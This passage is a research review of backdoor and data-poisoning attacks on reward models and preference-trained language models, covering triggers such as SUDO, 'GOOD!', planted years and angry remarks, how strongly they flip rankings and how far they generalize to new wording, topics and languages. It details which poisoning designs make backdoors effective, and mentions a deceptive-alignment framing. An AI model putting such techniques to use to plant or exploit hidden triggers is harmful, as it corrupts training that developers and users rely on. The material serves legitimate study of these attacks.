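The "GOOD!" experiment is in an appendix to *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, which is mainly about whether reward models detect when similar prompts call for different answers. The researchers also planted a whole sentence, "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!", in the same way and at the same 1% rate. The table gives the share of comparisons that rejected answers won when they contained the trigger.

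| Dataset | GPT-2, "GOOD!" | LLaMA, "GOOD!" | GPT-2, full sentence | LLaMA, full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 88.6% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| Translations | 85.6% | 86.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| News summaries | 82.0% | 83.3% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| Paraphrases of tweets | 88.4% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 87.3% |

The rates hardly depend on the task, as one would expect of a fixed bonus. The trigger sentence worked slightly better than the trigger word in seven of the eight comparisons.

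These percentages are not comparable with Rando and Tramèr's because the test pairs include those that the model would have ranked wrongly without any trigger. The unpoisoned LLaMA models ranked the rejected answer first in about 25% of test pairs, averaged over the four datasets. If "GOOD!" never corrected one of these wrong rankings, an average attack rate of 85.5% means that the word flipped about 81% of the pairs the model would have ranked correctly. For GPT-2, the same calculation gives about 80%.

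The appendix reports no attack rate for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the 81% comes from the praise itself. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that such phrases can easily sway clean models. Adding a warning to the better answer and an assurance to the worse one flipped 33% and 36% of the harmlessness pairs that two recent reward models had ranked correctly, and 76% for a third. That test was more aggressive, because it changed both answers and tried up to five pairs of phrases until one worked. Still, the results suggest that "GOOD!" probably has some effect on a clean model.

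Both answer triggers contain the word "GOOD", are in capitals and end in an exclamation mark. The researchers tested each model with its own trigger but not with the other one. Trying the single word on the models poisoned with the sentence would have been close to testing a fragment, and they could also have tried the sentence on the models poisoned with the word. Without these tests, a model could have learned to reward "GOOD", or any answer that opens with an exclamation in capitals, and its figures in the table would be the same.

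### Inside one poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026), the most recent of the three studies, covers four reward models, two of them from 2025. Only one has a backdoor, the 7B model that Rando and Tramèr released after poisoning 10% of its data with SUDO. The latest direct test of a poisoned reward model therefore uses a model from 2023, with the original trigger in its original position at the end of the prompt.

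The researchers measured the attack success rate, which the earlier accuracy figures could not show, by keeping only the pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger. On the harmlessness data, SUDO flipped 1,580 of these pairs, or 92.5%. Rando and Tramèr reported a triggered accuracy of 27.2% at the same poisoning rate. For both figures to hold, SUDO must also have corrected roughly four in five of the wrongly ranked pairs. The trigger therefore seems to make the model reverse its rankings, including the wrong ones, which agrees with the falling slope in the margin plot.

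Another test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Each pair contained a true answer and a false one, and in most cases neither was harmful. Without the trigger, the model ranked 63.6% of these pairs correctly, and adding SUDO reversed 96.9% of those correct rankings. If the trigger had reversed only the model's preference for refusing harmful requests over fulfilling them, it would have left most of these rankings unchanged. The poisoned pairs all came from the harmlessness data, yet the trigger also reversed whatever made the model favour the true answer.

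Ordinary changes to the answers had much less effect. The researchers looked for the words that most influenced each score and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds. This flipped 30.7% of the poisoned model's correct rankings on the harmlessness data, compared with 38% to 53% for the three models without a backdoor. Poisoning did not appear to make the model fragile in general, although the four models compared were quite different. The rewriting never involved the trigger, so the test does not show how the model responds to paraphrases of SUDO.

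The researchers examined the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent that state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary of 16,384. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognizable property of the text. The researchers took the internal state at the model's twelfth layer, averaged each feature's activity over the words of an answer, and compared the two answers in a pair.

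They then trained a small classifier to tell, from the differences between the two answers alone, whether SUDO was in the prompt and had flipped the ranking. On the harmlessness data, it was right 92.7% of the time with the dictionary features, but only 54.3% of the time with the raw internal states, little better than guessing. SUDO appears in the prompt and the features come from the answers, so the trigger must affect how the network processes each answer. Anything the trigger adds equally to both answers cancels in the differences, as C does in the margin, so the classifier detects a trace of the part of the trigger's effect that can change a ranking.

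The researchers also ranked all 16,384 features by how much the trigger increased their average activity, then switched off the top 200. This restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the flipped pairs, while 95.6% of the ordinary pairs that the model had ranked correctly stayed correct. Switching off 200 random features restored 14.1% of the flipped pairs. Subtracting the average difference between triggered and ordinary internal states, a common method that doesn't use a dictionary, restored 0.8%.

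About 1% of the dictionary accounts for most of the reversal, which suggests a compact mechanism. When the researchers applied the same procedure to flips caused by rewording the answers, it did no better than random choice, and the changes were spread over many features. When they marked the words that contributed most to the selected features, SUDO stood out.

A compact mechanism could still have a broad trigger. The researchers chose the 200 features by comparing prompts with and without SUDO, so a feature could qualify by recognizing that exact string, or by responding to any out-of-place word in capitals or to computer commands ("sudo" is the command that gives a user administrator rights on many systems). Running other strings through the same features would show whether they also activate on those, but the researchers did not try variants of the trigger.

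They did check whether their method transfers to new versions of the other two manipulations, using an unpoisoned model. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the warnings and endorsements were written in new words. A detector built around SUDO might similarly lose some accuracy on a near copy, even if the copy still flips the ranking.

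### What has been tested since 2023

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models that grade answers by writing out a verdict, such as a mark from 1 to 5. These judges do some of the same work as a reward model, but they learn to write the right mark as text and are not trained with the pairwise loss. The poisoning added the rare token "cf" to 10% of the training examples and gave those examples the top mark. A judge built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then raised its average mark for the attacker's answers from 1.5 to 4.9, and gave the top mark 94% of the time.

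The choice of examples to poison made a large difference. The 94% rate came from adding "cf" to answers that deserved a lower mark and raising their marks, so that only the token could explain the new marks. When Tong and colleagues instead added it to answers that already had the top mark, the judge gave the attacker's answers full marks about 1% of the time. The quality of the training answers already explained their marks, so the judge didn't need to learn the token. Swapping the labels in a preference pair pushes a reward model to use the trigger, just as raising the marks did.

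Putting "cf" in the instruction instead of the answer gave the attacker the top mark 60% of the time. This result does not transfer to reward models. A judge that gives marks can learn to raise them for every answer to a triggered instruction, but the pairwise loss does not train a reward model to make this shared shift C.

Tong and colleagues also planted a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers. The style gave the attacker the top mark 62.5% of the time, and the structure did so 87.5% of the time. Triggers of this kind might reveal a broader rule, but the judge graded answers from a second model that Tong and colleagues had trained to produce the planted trigger every time. The test therefore does not show how far an answer could depart from the planted style before the judge returned to honest marks.

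A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that scores a poisoned reward model on paraphrases, misspellings or fragments of its trigger. Dutta and colleagues came closest to testing unseen triggers in a pipeline with a reward model, running part of their angry-language attack through PPO. They measured what the final policies wrote but published no scores from the reward models.

Every one of these tests on reward models used the exact planted trigger, so the direct evidence is consistent with all three accounts of what the model learned.

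The missing experiment would be easy to run because Rando and Tramèr's poisoned model is public. An experimenter could replace SUDO with "sudo", "SUDOO", "SU", "ROOT" and an unrelated capitalized word, and run each version through the poisoned model and a clean one. The poisoned model ranks about 1,700 of the harmlessness test pairs correctly, enough to measure a flip rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. If the model has learned only the exact string, none of the substitutes should flip more pairs in the poisoned model than in the clean one. If it also responds to near copies, "SUDOO" should flip many pairs and "ROOT" few. If it has learned a rule about odd capitalized words, it should respond to "ROOT" and the unrelated word almost as strongly as to SUDO.

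## Triggers on topics and conversations unlike the poisoned ones

Researchers can also keep the planted trigger unchanged and vary the prompt around it. Rando and Tramèr did this after poisoning only prompts about murder. No training pair combined the trigger, SUDO, with another topic, so a rule that applies only to murder prompts fits the data as well as one that applies to every prompt.

The table shows how often the 7B reward models ranked the harmless answer higher when SUDO was in the prompt. The last column compares them with models whose poisoned pairs came from all topics, and a negative number means the single-topic attack did more damage.

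| Poisoning rate | Accuracy with SUDO, only murder prompts poisoned | Difference from random poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54.4% | +11.9 points |
| 1% | 36.3% | −6.0 points |
| 3% | 30.2% | −8.0 points |
| 4% | 28.2% | −2.2 points |
| 5% | 29.2% | +1.0 point |

These figures are evidence of generalization only if the test prompts cover other topics, and they do. Rando and Tramèr tested these models on the same harmlessness pairs as the others. They do not say how many of the pairs concern murder, but murder prompts alone can't explain the result. Without the trigger, the model poisoned at 5% ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. If SUDO affected only murder prompts and made the model rank every one of them wrongly, murder would have to make up 61% of the test set for accuracy to fall to 29.2%. If it made up 10%, accuracy would still be about 67%. The reward model must have reversed its ranking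 on many other topics too.

All of these prompts come from one dataset, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The single-topic result shows that the trigger spread from one harmful topic to others, but not whether it spreads to ordinary requests. The TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions, differ more from the poisoned prompts, but the model tested on them was trained on poisoned pairs from all harmful topics.

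### A narrower trigger in the policy

The trigger stayed closer to its original topic in the policy than in the reward model. When only the most harmful conversations about murder were poisoned, the attack on the policy worked at a poisoning rate of 3%, compared with 5% for random poisoning. But Rando and Tramèr report that it worked mainly on prompts related to murder and little on other harmful topics. If the reward model behind this policy resembled the one in the table, it reversed its ranking across the test set while the policy misbehaved on only part of it.

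The prompts used in reinforcement learning probably explain this. At a 3% poisoning rate, about 1,280 of the reused training prompts contained SUDO, and all of them were about murder. The policy could earn a high score for harmful answers to these prompts. It was never given a prompt about fraud that ended in SUDO, so it had no chance to earn a high score for a harmful answer to one.

Random poisoning added the trigger to prompts sampled from the whole dataset. Rando and Tramèr say the resulting backdoor works on prompts and topics not seen in training, but most topics in the test set had probably appeared with SUDO somewhere among the 2,127 prompts poisoned at the 5% rate. The result is therefore better evidence that the trigger works on new prompts than that it works on new topics. Some of the new prompts were multi-turn conversations. In one published example, the assistant had already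 objected to the user's plan, but a 13B policy poisoned at 5% went along with it when SUDO followed the last message. Dutta and colleagues also found that an angry message sent after a refusal activated their DPO backdoor within three attempts 75% of the time.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy answers. In two passes of PPO over data poisoned at 3%, their policy answered about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than in one pass at 5%. The attack then worked, but less well than at 5%. The reward models also differed, since SUDO had a weaker effect on the one poisoned at 3%.

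### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce given answers word by word, with no reward. Rando and Tramèr suspected that PPO made the trigger general, so they trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. On the same test prompts, these models did not show the general SUDO backdoor that appeared after PPO. They concluded that RLHF was responsible for the generalization.

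That comparison removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which of them spread the trigger. The fine-tuned models were also less safe to begin with, which left less for a trigger to undo. In the unpoisoned runs, PPO made answers much less harmful than fine-tuning alone had.

Later work found that fine-tuning can spread a trigger to new prompts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful questions with a trigger and a harmful answer, an equal number of harmful questions with a refusal, and ordinary instructions. The trigger then worked on held-out harmful questions. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.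 The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, though, so the experiment tests whether the trigger works on new questions more than on new subjects.

The disagreement may come from the different starting models. Souly and colleagues began with a chat model that already refused harmful requests, and a few examples could teach it when to stop refusing. Rando and Tramèr began with a pretrained LLaMA-2 that had to learn both refusal and the exception to it from the same data. Neither team varied the starting model, so this explanation is only plausible.

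### Reinforcement learning with no reward model

Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the method is essentially robust to poisoned preferences because it uses no human comparisons that could be corrupted.

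An attacker can still poison the prompts when a program checks the answers. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to the training data and did not change the checking program. Each prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. This setup has no learned reward model, so any generalization must come from the policy.

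They compared this attack with ordinary fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples, using a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate on two sets of tests. One set contains benchmark questions that seek harmful information and do not overlap with the poisoned requests. The other contains requests for the model to carry out harmful tasks as an agent or to write harmful code.

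| Training | Benchmark questions | Agent and coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 13.9% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| Verifiable rewards | 68.9% | 81.9% |

Fine-tuning raised harmful behaviour by 65 points on new questions of a familiar kind but by only 17 points on the agent and coding tasks. Reinforcement learning raised it by 55 points on the questions and 60 on the tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, this is because fine-tuning makes the model memorize specific pairs of prompts and answers, while reinforcement learning finds and amplifies rare harmful answers that the model already gives.

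The comparison can't establish this explanation, because the two attacks used different triggers. The fine-tuned model learned a single made-up word. The other model's trigger was a long set of instructions with worked examples, which weakens a model's refusals a little even without poisoning. Adding it to an unpoisoned Qwen model with seven billion parameters raised the average success rate over three benchmarks from 14% to 23%. After poisoning, the rate was 65%. So about 9 points of the 51-point increase came from the trigger's wording, and the rest needed the training. A long instruction may also give a model more to carry over to an unfamiliar task than one odd word does. An experimenter would have to plant the same trigger with both methods to settle the matter.

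Guo and colleagues also tried Rando and Tramèr's method, which poisons a reward model and then runs PPO. The resulting backdoor activated least often of the three. Guo and colleagues reported its success on benchmark questions but not on the agent and coding tasks, where a comparison between a learned reward and a programmed one would have been most useful.

### The same trigger in other languages

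A prompt in another language shares almost no words with the poisoned ones. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned multilingual models, without a reward model, on instructions in 12 languages and poisoned 20% of the examples in only one or two of those languages. The trigger was a short, harmless sentence at the end of the instruction, and in one version the model was trained to reply with a fixed hateful phrase.

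In their main tests, He and colleagues translated the trigger into the language of each prompt. After they poisoned training data in Spanish and Indonesian, a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters gave the hateful reply to 95% of triggered English prompts, 98.7% of French ones and 92.3% of Chinese ones. The rate was 46.8% in Russian, 8% in Japanese and 0% in German. They attribute the weak results to those languages being missing from BLOOM's pretraining data.

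These tests change the trigger along with the prompt. When He and colleagues kept one English trigger sentence for all 12 languages, the average success rate for the hateful reply rose above 95%, about 35 points higher than with translated triggers. With an average that high, every language must have been above 40%, so the model did respond to the English trigger in German prompts. The earlier failure came from translating the trigger into German. This fits their explanation, because a model that knows little German may recognize the English sentence at the end of a German prompt but not connect the German translation with it.

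The English trigger did worse at making the model refuse in the user's own language. It succeeded on only 10% of test prompts, and most of the failures were refusals in Spanish or Indonesian. The trigger affected new prompts, but the model's behaviour still reflected the poisoned examples.

The trigger generalized further in more capable models. GPT-4o, poisoned only in French, refused in the language of the prompt an average of 99.5% of triggered requests across the 12 languages, even when the triggers were translated. A more prominent result, an average of 99% across 26 languages, is weaker evidence about new prompts because the instructions stayed in the poisoned languages, French or Chinese, and only the language of the requested answer changed.

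Backdoors can transfer less easily to new tasks than to new languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes backdoors triggered by the language of the prompt. Simple versions work only on the tasks in the poisoned data, and the BadLingual attack needed additional adversarial training to work on unseen tasks.

A reward model can reverse its ranking in a new language only if it recognizes the trigger and the change D(y) that the trigger makes to an answer's score depends on the same quality of the answer as it did in English. A network that represents refusals differently in English and Japanese could recognize SUDO in a Japanese prompt and still leave the ranking unchanged.

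### Separating the reward model's part from the policy's

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a poisoning attack with no trigger. The poisoned pairs, 1% to 5% of the data, favoured answers that praised or criticized a chosen company, organization or group. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the poisoned reward model picked the best, and the policy trained on those picks. In 10 of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment, the top answer to at least 95% of test prompts contained the planted opinion. The opinion appeared even when the prompt was unrelated to the subject.

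They then had a clean reward model choose from the same answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round, it picked few answers with the planted opinion, although the policy was writing them and the poisoned model preferred them. It picked many only once most of the answers contained the opinion. The poisoned reward model therefore caused much of the early spread of the opinion, but it could reward only what the policy already wrote. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned policy included the opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers. It also generally needed a reward model that preferred the poisoned answer to the original good one at least 82.8% of the time, with one exception among the 24 cases.

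A similar exchange would work for the single-topic trigger. An experimenter could poison a reward model on murder prompts alone and measure its margins on pairs about fraud, with and without SUDO. They could then use that reward model to train two policies, one on prompts where SUDO appears only with murder and one on prompts where it also appears with fraud. If the margins on fraud turn negative but only the second policy gives harmful answers about fraud, the reward model generalized and the first policy lacked the prompts to learn from it. If the margins stay positive and the first policy still gives harmful answers about fraud, the policy generalized. Both policies should start from a model fine-tuned on clean data, to rule out the fine-tuning stage as the source.

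## Preference-trained models tested with triggers they had not seen

Rando and Tramèr kept the word SUDO and changed the prompts around it. Other researchers have kept the kind of prompt and used a trigger that was missing from the training data. They ran nearly all of these tests on chat models trained with DPO and measured what the models wrote, so the results are indirect evidence about reward models. But they are the most direct evidence so far on whether poisoned comparisons can teach a rule, a tone or a topic.

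### A boundary between years

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added a line giving the current year to every training prompt. The 1.5% of pairs dated 2024 and the 1.5% dated 2025 had poisoned labels. The other 97% kept their original labels and were split evenly between 2022 and 2023. The researchers then tested the models with every year from 2020 to 2027, four of which had not appeared in the training data.

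The poisoned labels favoured answers that were worse in one chosen respect, such as helpfulness. In the pairs Fu and colleagues prepared for their main attack on helpfulness, the two answers had nearly the same overall rating, but the one labelled better averaged 2.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other 4.3. A successful attack makes the model's own answers less helpful when the prompt contains the trigger. The researchers measured this with ArmoRM, an unpoisoned reward model that rates several qualities separately. Trained on clean data, Llama-3-8b averaged 63.7 for helpfulness and 71.4 for truthfulness, and Qwen-1.5-14b averaged 63.0 and 71.0.

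They ran the same experiment with version numbers. Versions 0.8 and 0.9 had honest labels, 1.1 and 1.2 had poisoned ones, and 0.6, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.4 appeared only in the tests. The table's first column of scores gives the range over the two clean values and the two unseen values below them.

| Trigger, quality and model | Clean and earlier values | First planted value | Second planted value | One step beyond | Two steps beyond |
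|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year, helpfulness, Llama | 63.0–63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Year, helpfulness, Qwen | 62.7–63.1 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Year, truthfulness, Llama | 71.0–71.4 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| Year, truthfulness, Qwen | 70.7–71.6 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Version, helpfulness, Llama | 63.1–63.2 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Version, helpfulness, Qwen | 62.1–62.6 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
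| Version, truthfulness, Llama | 70.7–71.2 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| Version, truthfulness, Qwen | 70.9–71.3 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 61.8 | 62.4 |

Changing one digit of the year, from 2023 to 2024, cut Llama's helpfulness score by more than half. In Llama, the unseen years 2026 and 2027 had 98% and 87% of the effect of the planted years, while the unseen years 2020 and 2021 had no effect. In Qwen, both later years had 99% of the effect. Llama's score rose four points from 2026 to 2027, so the effect seems to weaken slightly as the year gets further from the planted ones. Random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain this rise, because the scores for the four clean or earlier years are within half a point of each other.

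### "Later than 2023" or something about the digits

The training data are consistent with many rules, and testing on unseen years eliminates some of them. A model that had learned to give bad answers only for 2024 and 2025 would have answered normally for 2026 and 2027, and one that had learned to give bad answers for every year except 2022 and 2023 would have given them for 2020 and 2021.

All eight results fit a rule that any year after 2023 triggers bad answers. They also fit a rule that any year whose last digit is 4 or more does so, because all the test years begin with 202. Testing 2019 and 2031 would distinguish these rules. Under the first, the model should answer normally for 2019 and badly for 2031, and under the second it should do the opposite.

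The model might also treat an unseen year like the trained year it most resembles. It would then respond to 2026 and 2027 as it does to 2025, and to 2020 and 2021 as it does to 2022, without needing any sense of the order of years. The effect should fade for years further away, which fits Llama's helpfulness scores better than Qwen's. Two years beyond the planted ones is too close to tell, and a test with 2060 would be more informative.

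Llama's truthfulness scores suggest that the model has some sense of the order of the years. The score fell by about 9 points for 2024 and 14 for 2025, the planted years, and by 18 for 2026 and 19 for 2027, which were unseen. If the model had treated the unseen years like the nearest planted year, the drop would have stayed at about 14 points. The larger drops suggest that the model responds to a quantity that increases with the year, although that quantity could still be the size of the last digit. Qwen's truthfulness scores don't show the same growth. They fell by only about 4 points for the planted years and by less than 3 for 2027.

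The position of the boundary may also have made the trigger easier to learn. Qwen-1.5 came out in February 2024 and Llama 3 in April 2024, so their pretraining data can have contained little text written in 2024 or later. That data would have described 2022 and 2023 largely as the recent past, and 2024 and 2025 largely in plans and forecasts. The models may therefore already have represented the two periods differently, and training could have linked the bad behaviour to that difference. An experimenter could check this by moving the boundary to, say, 2010.

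Version numbers avoid that problem but have a worse one, because every clean version starts with 0 and every poisoned version starts with 1. A model that responds only to the first digit would give the same results without distinguishing earlier versions from later ones. Testing version 2.0 would have helped separate these explanations, but that test is missing. Llama's loss of helpfulness also shrank from 13 points at version 1.1 to 9 at 1.2, 7 at 1.3 and 7 at 1.4. The loss began shrinking between 1.1 and 1.2, the two planted versions, which had the same number of poisoned pairs, so the unfamiliarity of the later versions can't fully explain it. Qwen's loss stayed between 25 and 26 points throughout.

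### What the clean years did

The pairs with 2022 and 2023 are counterexamples that narrow the trigger. They teach the model that the line about the current year is harmless in itself, and that the honest ranking holds even for a year one digit away from a planted one. This probably explains why the trigger's boundary is so sharp on the side of earlier years. No honest pair contained a year after 2025, so nothing in the data limited the trigger there, and the bad behaviour spread to later years.

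The same design limits what the experiment shows about ordinary use, where most prompts don't contain a year. Every training prompt did, so the models never learned how to respond to prompts without one. Fu and colleagues published no scores for the year-poisoned models on such prompts.

The poisoned labels directly rewarded worse answers for later years, and the models extended this to years just outside the data. Fu and colleagues describe this result as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once in use. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it did not test whether a model would adopt such a policy without those labels.

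### Rewordings of a fixed phrase

In their main attack, Fu and colleagues added the sentence "What do you think?" to the end of the poisoned prompts and no similar sentence to the clean ones. At test time, they tried six other requests for an opinion in its place. The table gives the drop in the helpfulness score compared with a clean model.

| Sentence at the end of the prompt | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
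|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" (planted) | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| "What are your thoughts?" | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| "What's your opinion on this?" | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| "What's your take on the matter?" | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| "Can you share your perspective?" | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| "How would you interpret this?" | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| "How do you see it?" | 2.4 | 6.5 |

On average, a rewording had 18% of the planted sentence's effect in Llama and 26% in Qwen. The models had therefore learned a trigger broader than the exact string but much narrower than "the user asks for an opinion". All seven sentences have roughly the same meaning, but the three rewordings that begin with "What" had the largest effects in both models, and the strongest of them also contains a word with the same root as "think". This suggests that the models responded more to wording than to meaning, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that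 DPO's implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words.

The smallest drops may have nothing to do with poisoning. Adding "How do you see it?" to a factual question could lead even a clean model to answer slightly less helpfully, and Fu and colleagues did not test the clean model with the added sentences. In the attack on truthfulness, the three weakest rewordings lowered the score by 3 to 4 points in both models, compared with 15 points for the planted sentence in Llama and 11 in Qwen. One would expect a steady loss of that size if any extra question slightly lowered the score.

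The year experiment produced much wider generalization than the rewordings did, but it had advantages. It planted two triggers that differed in a single digit, and the honest pairs contained the rest of the line, so only the digit could explain the swapped labels. When the trigger is a single fixed sentence, more than one part of it could explain them, as in the five-token example.

### Angry messages as triggers

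Dutta and colleagues planted many triggers at once, all of them short, angry remarks. Their poisoned pairs combined these remarks with violent requests, and they asked whether the model would also misbehave after an angry remark it had never seen.

GPT-4.1 wrote the remarks, each 8 to 12 words long. Six of the seven topics, such as work, sport and politics, had 20 scenarios each. Within each scenario, the remarks varied in features such as intensity, sarcasm and medium (an email or a phone call, for instance). The seventh topic contained general angry statements. The training set had 4,700 remarks and the test set had 560. For each scenario, 35 style combinations went into training and 4 into testing. If a test remark complains about a cancelled business deal, for example, the training set also contains complaints about the same deal in other styles. Three reviewers read a random tenth of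 the training set and judged about 97% of those remarks to be mainly angry.

Dutta and colleagues report three rates. The attack success rate covers violent prompts with remarks from training, and the generalized attack success rate covers violent prompts with held-out remarks. The unintended harm rate is meant to measure misbehaviour outside the target. Each rate uses 200 test items, and GPT-4.1 classified each answer as harmful or not. A human annotator labelled 200 answers without seeing GPT-4.1's labels and agreed with 98.5% of them.

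The clearest comparison is between models poisoned with different triggers and tested on the same held-out angry remarks. At a 10% poisoning rate, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 51.2% of the time after poisoning with SUDO and 85.6% of the time after poisoning with varied angry remarks. The table gives the same measure for four smaller models. For the last column, the researchers chose the 2,000 remarks to represent the whole collection instead of picking them at random.

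| Model | SUDO | One random angry remark | 2,000 random angry remarks | 2,000 representative angry remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 46.7% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 32.0% | 32.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.2% | 55.8% | 62.6% | 82.6% |

Training with varied triggers made the models respond to a broader range of triggers. After training on 2,000 representative remarks, the three Llama models gave harmful answers almost as often with held-out remarks as with those from training. The largest gap was 4 points.

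A single random remark generalized little better than SUDO. It worked well as a trigger itself, but it raised the rate of harmful answers to other angry remarks by at most 5 points, and not at all in OPT. The linear model described earlier split the effect of one repeated angry sentence evenly between the sentence and its anger, but these networks relied mostly on the sentence. Some single remarks generalized better. Using the one closest to the middle of the collection raised the rates in the three Llama models to between 53.5% and 65.1%.

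### Why the SUDO figure is not a measure of false activation

The 51.2% does not by itself show false activation, meaning that an angry remark sets off a SUDO backdoor about half the time. Showing that would require a clean model's rate on the same angry, violent prompts, which Dutta and colleagues do not publish in the main text or the appendices. A clean model of this kind may already answer many of these prompts harmfully. Without its rate, the difference between a poisoned and a clean model, which Shen and colleagues recommend measuring, is unknown.

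The unintended harm rate doesn't show how often a model answers violent prompts harmfully without a trigger, because it combines results from 50 violent prompts without a remark, 100 harmless requests without one, and 50 harmless requests with an angry remark. For Llama-3.2-1B with the representative remarks, the rate was 20.7%, or about 41 harmful answers out of 200. Anywhere from none to all of these could have come from the violent prompts, so the model could have answered anywhere from 0% to 83% of those prompts harmfully.

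The effect of the poisoning rate gives a rough clue to whether anger sets off the SUDO backdoor. When the researchers raised SUDO poisoning from 1% to 10%, harmful answers to held-out angry remarks rose by 4.5 to 7.5 points in the three smaller Llama models, and the unintended harm rate rose by 3.7 to 5.9 points. If anger were setting off the backdoor, the first increase would probably be much larger than the second. The similar increases suggest that heavier poisoning made the models slightly less safe in general. In OPT the increases were 12 and 5 points, so some false activation is possible there.

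Comparisons between the columns of the table are more reliable because the models in each row have the same starting point, poisoning rate and kind of poisoned prompt, but different triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing SUDO with varied angry remarks accounts for a 34-point difference, regardless of what the clean model would have done.

### Whether the shared property is anger

The held-out remarks resemble the training remarks in ways other than their anger. GPT-4.1 wrote both sets from the same instructions, their lengths are similar, and most of the held-out remarks come from scenarios also in the training set. Dutta and colleagues therefore built a second test set in the same styles, on two new topics with ten scenarios each.

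Models trained on representative remarks did as well on the new topics as on the old ones. At 10% poisoning, the rates were 79.3% for Llama-3.2-1B, 80.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 84.8% for Llama-2-7B. SUDO-poisoned models had rates between 43% and 49%. Results for random remarks were less consistent. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 63.0% on familiar topics to 46.0% on new ones, no better than after SUDO poisoning, while the two larger models hardly changed. The smallest model may have partly learned the topics of the random remarks, since it generalized well when trained on representative ones.

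Topic is then an unlikely explanation for the best results, but other explanations are possible. Dutta and colleagues note that joining triggers to prompts at random makes the text less coherent. For example, a remark about a badly run football match has nothing to do with a request for help with a robbery. A model might therefore have learned to misbehave when an unrelated, informal sentence follows a violent request, whatever the sentence's mood. Violence alone can't be the rule, because at the 10% rate only about half of the violent training prompts carried a remark, and the others kept their honest labels. But no honest pair combined a violent request with an added calm sentence, so the poisoned data had no counterexample to the rule that ignores mood.

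The researchers built a second collection of remarks, this time expressing fear, trained new models on them and obtained similar results. At 10% poisoning, held-out fearful remarks led to harmful answers 77.2% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 79.8% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 50% after SUDO poisoning. The researchers tested each emotion only on models poisoned with that emotion. Testing the anger models on the fearful remarks, and on a fourth set of calm remarks from the same generator, would show whether the trigger is anger, strong feeling in general or just an extra sentence.

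### The influence-function argument

Dutta and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect generalization. They consider how a model trained on clean pairs changes when one poisoned pair receives slightly more weight in the DPO loss. The model's parameters shift slightly toward favouring the harmful answer on that pair, and they shift further in directions where the clean loss is flat, meaning that clean data barely constrain the model there.

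The change in parameters also raises the margin of the harmful answer on another prompt when the two prompts move the parameters in similar directions. Dutta and colleagues assume that prompts with similar internal representations do this, at least within small groups of similar prompts. An angry remark near the middle of such a group is close to many others, so training on it should affect more unseen remarks than training on one at the edge. They also argue that ordinary training data contain few highly emotional prompts, which leaves the directions associated with emotion relatively flat.

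This last step is another form of the counterexample argument. A preference dataset with many angry but honestly labelled violent prompts should narrow the trigger, but the experiments did not test this.

The derivation holds for a vanishingly small amount of poisoned data, whereas the experiments altered 1% to 10% of the pairs. The argument assumes that similar representations have similar effects, and it ignores influence between different groups of remarks. It explains why nearby remarks should work, but it does not by itself predict that the representative remarks would work equally well on new topics, as they did.

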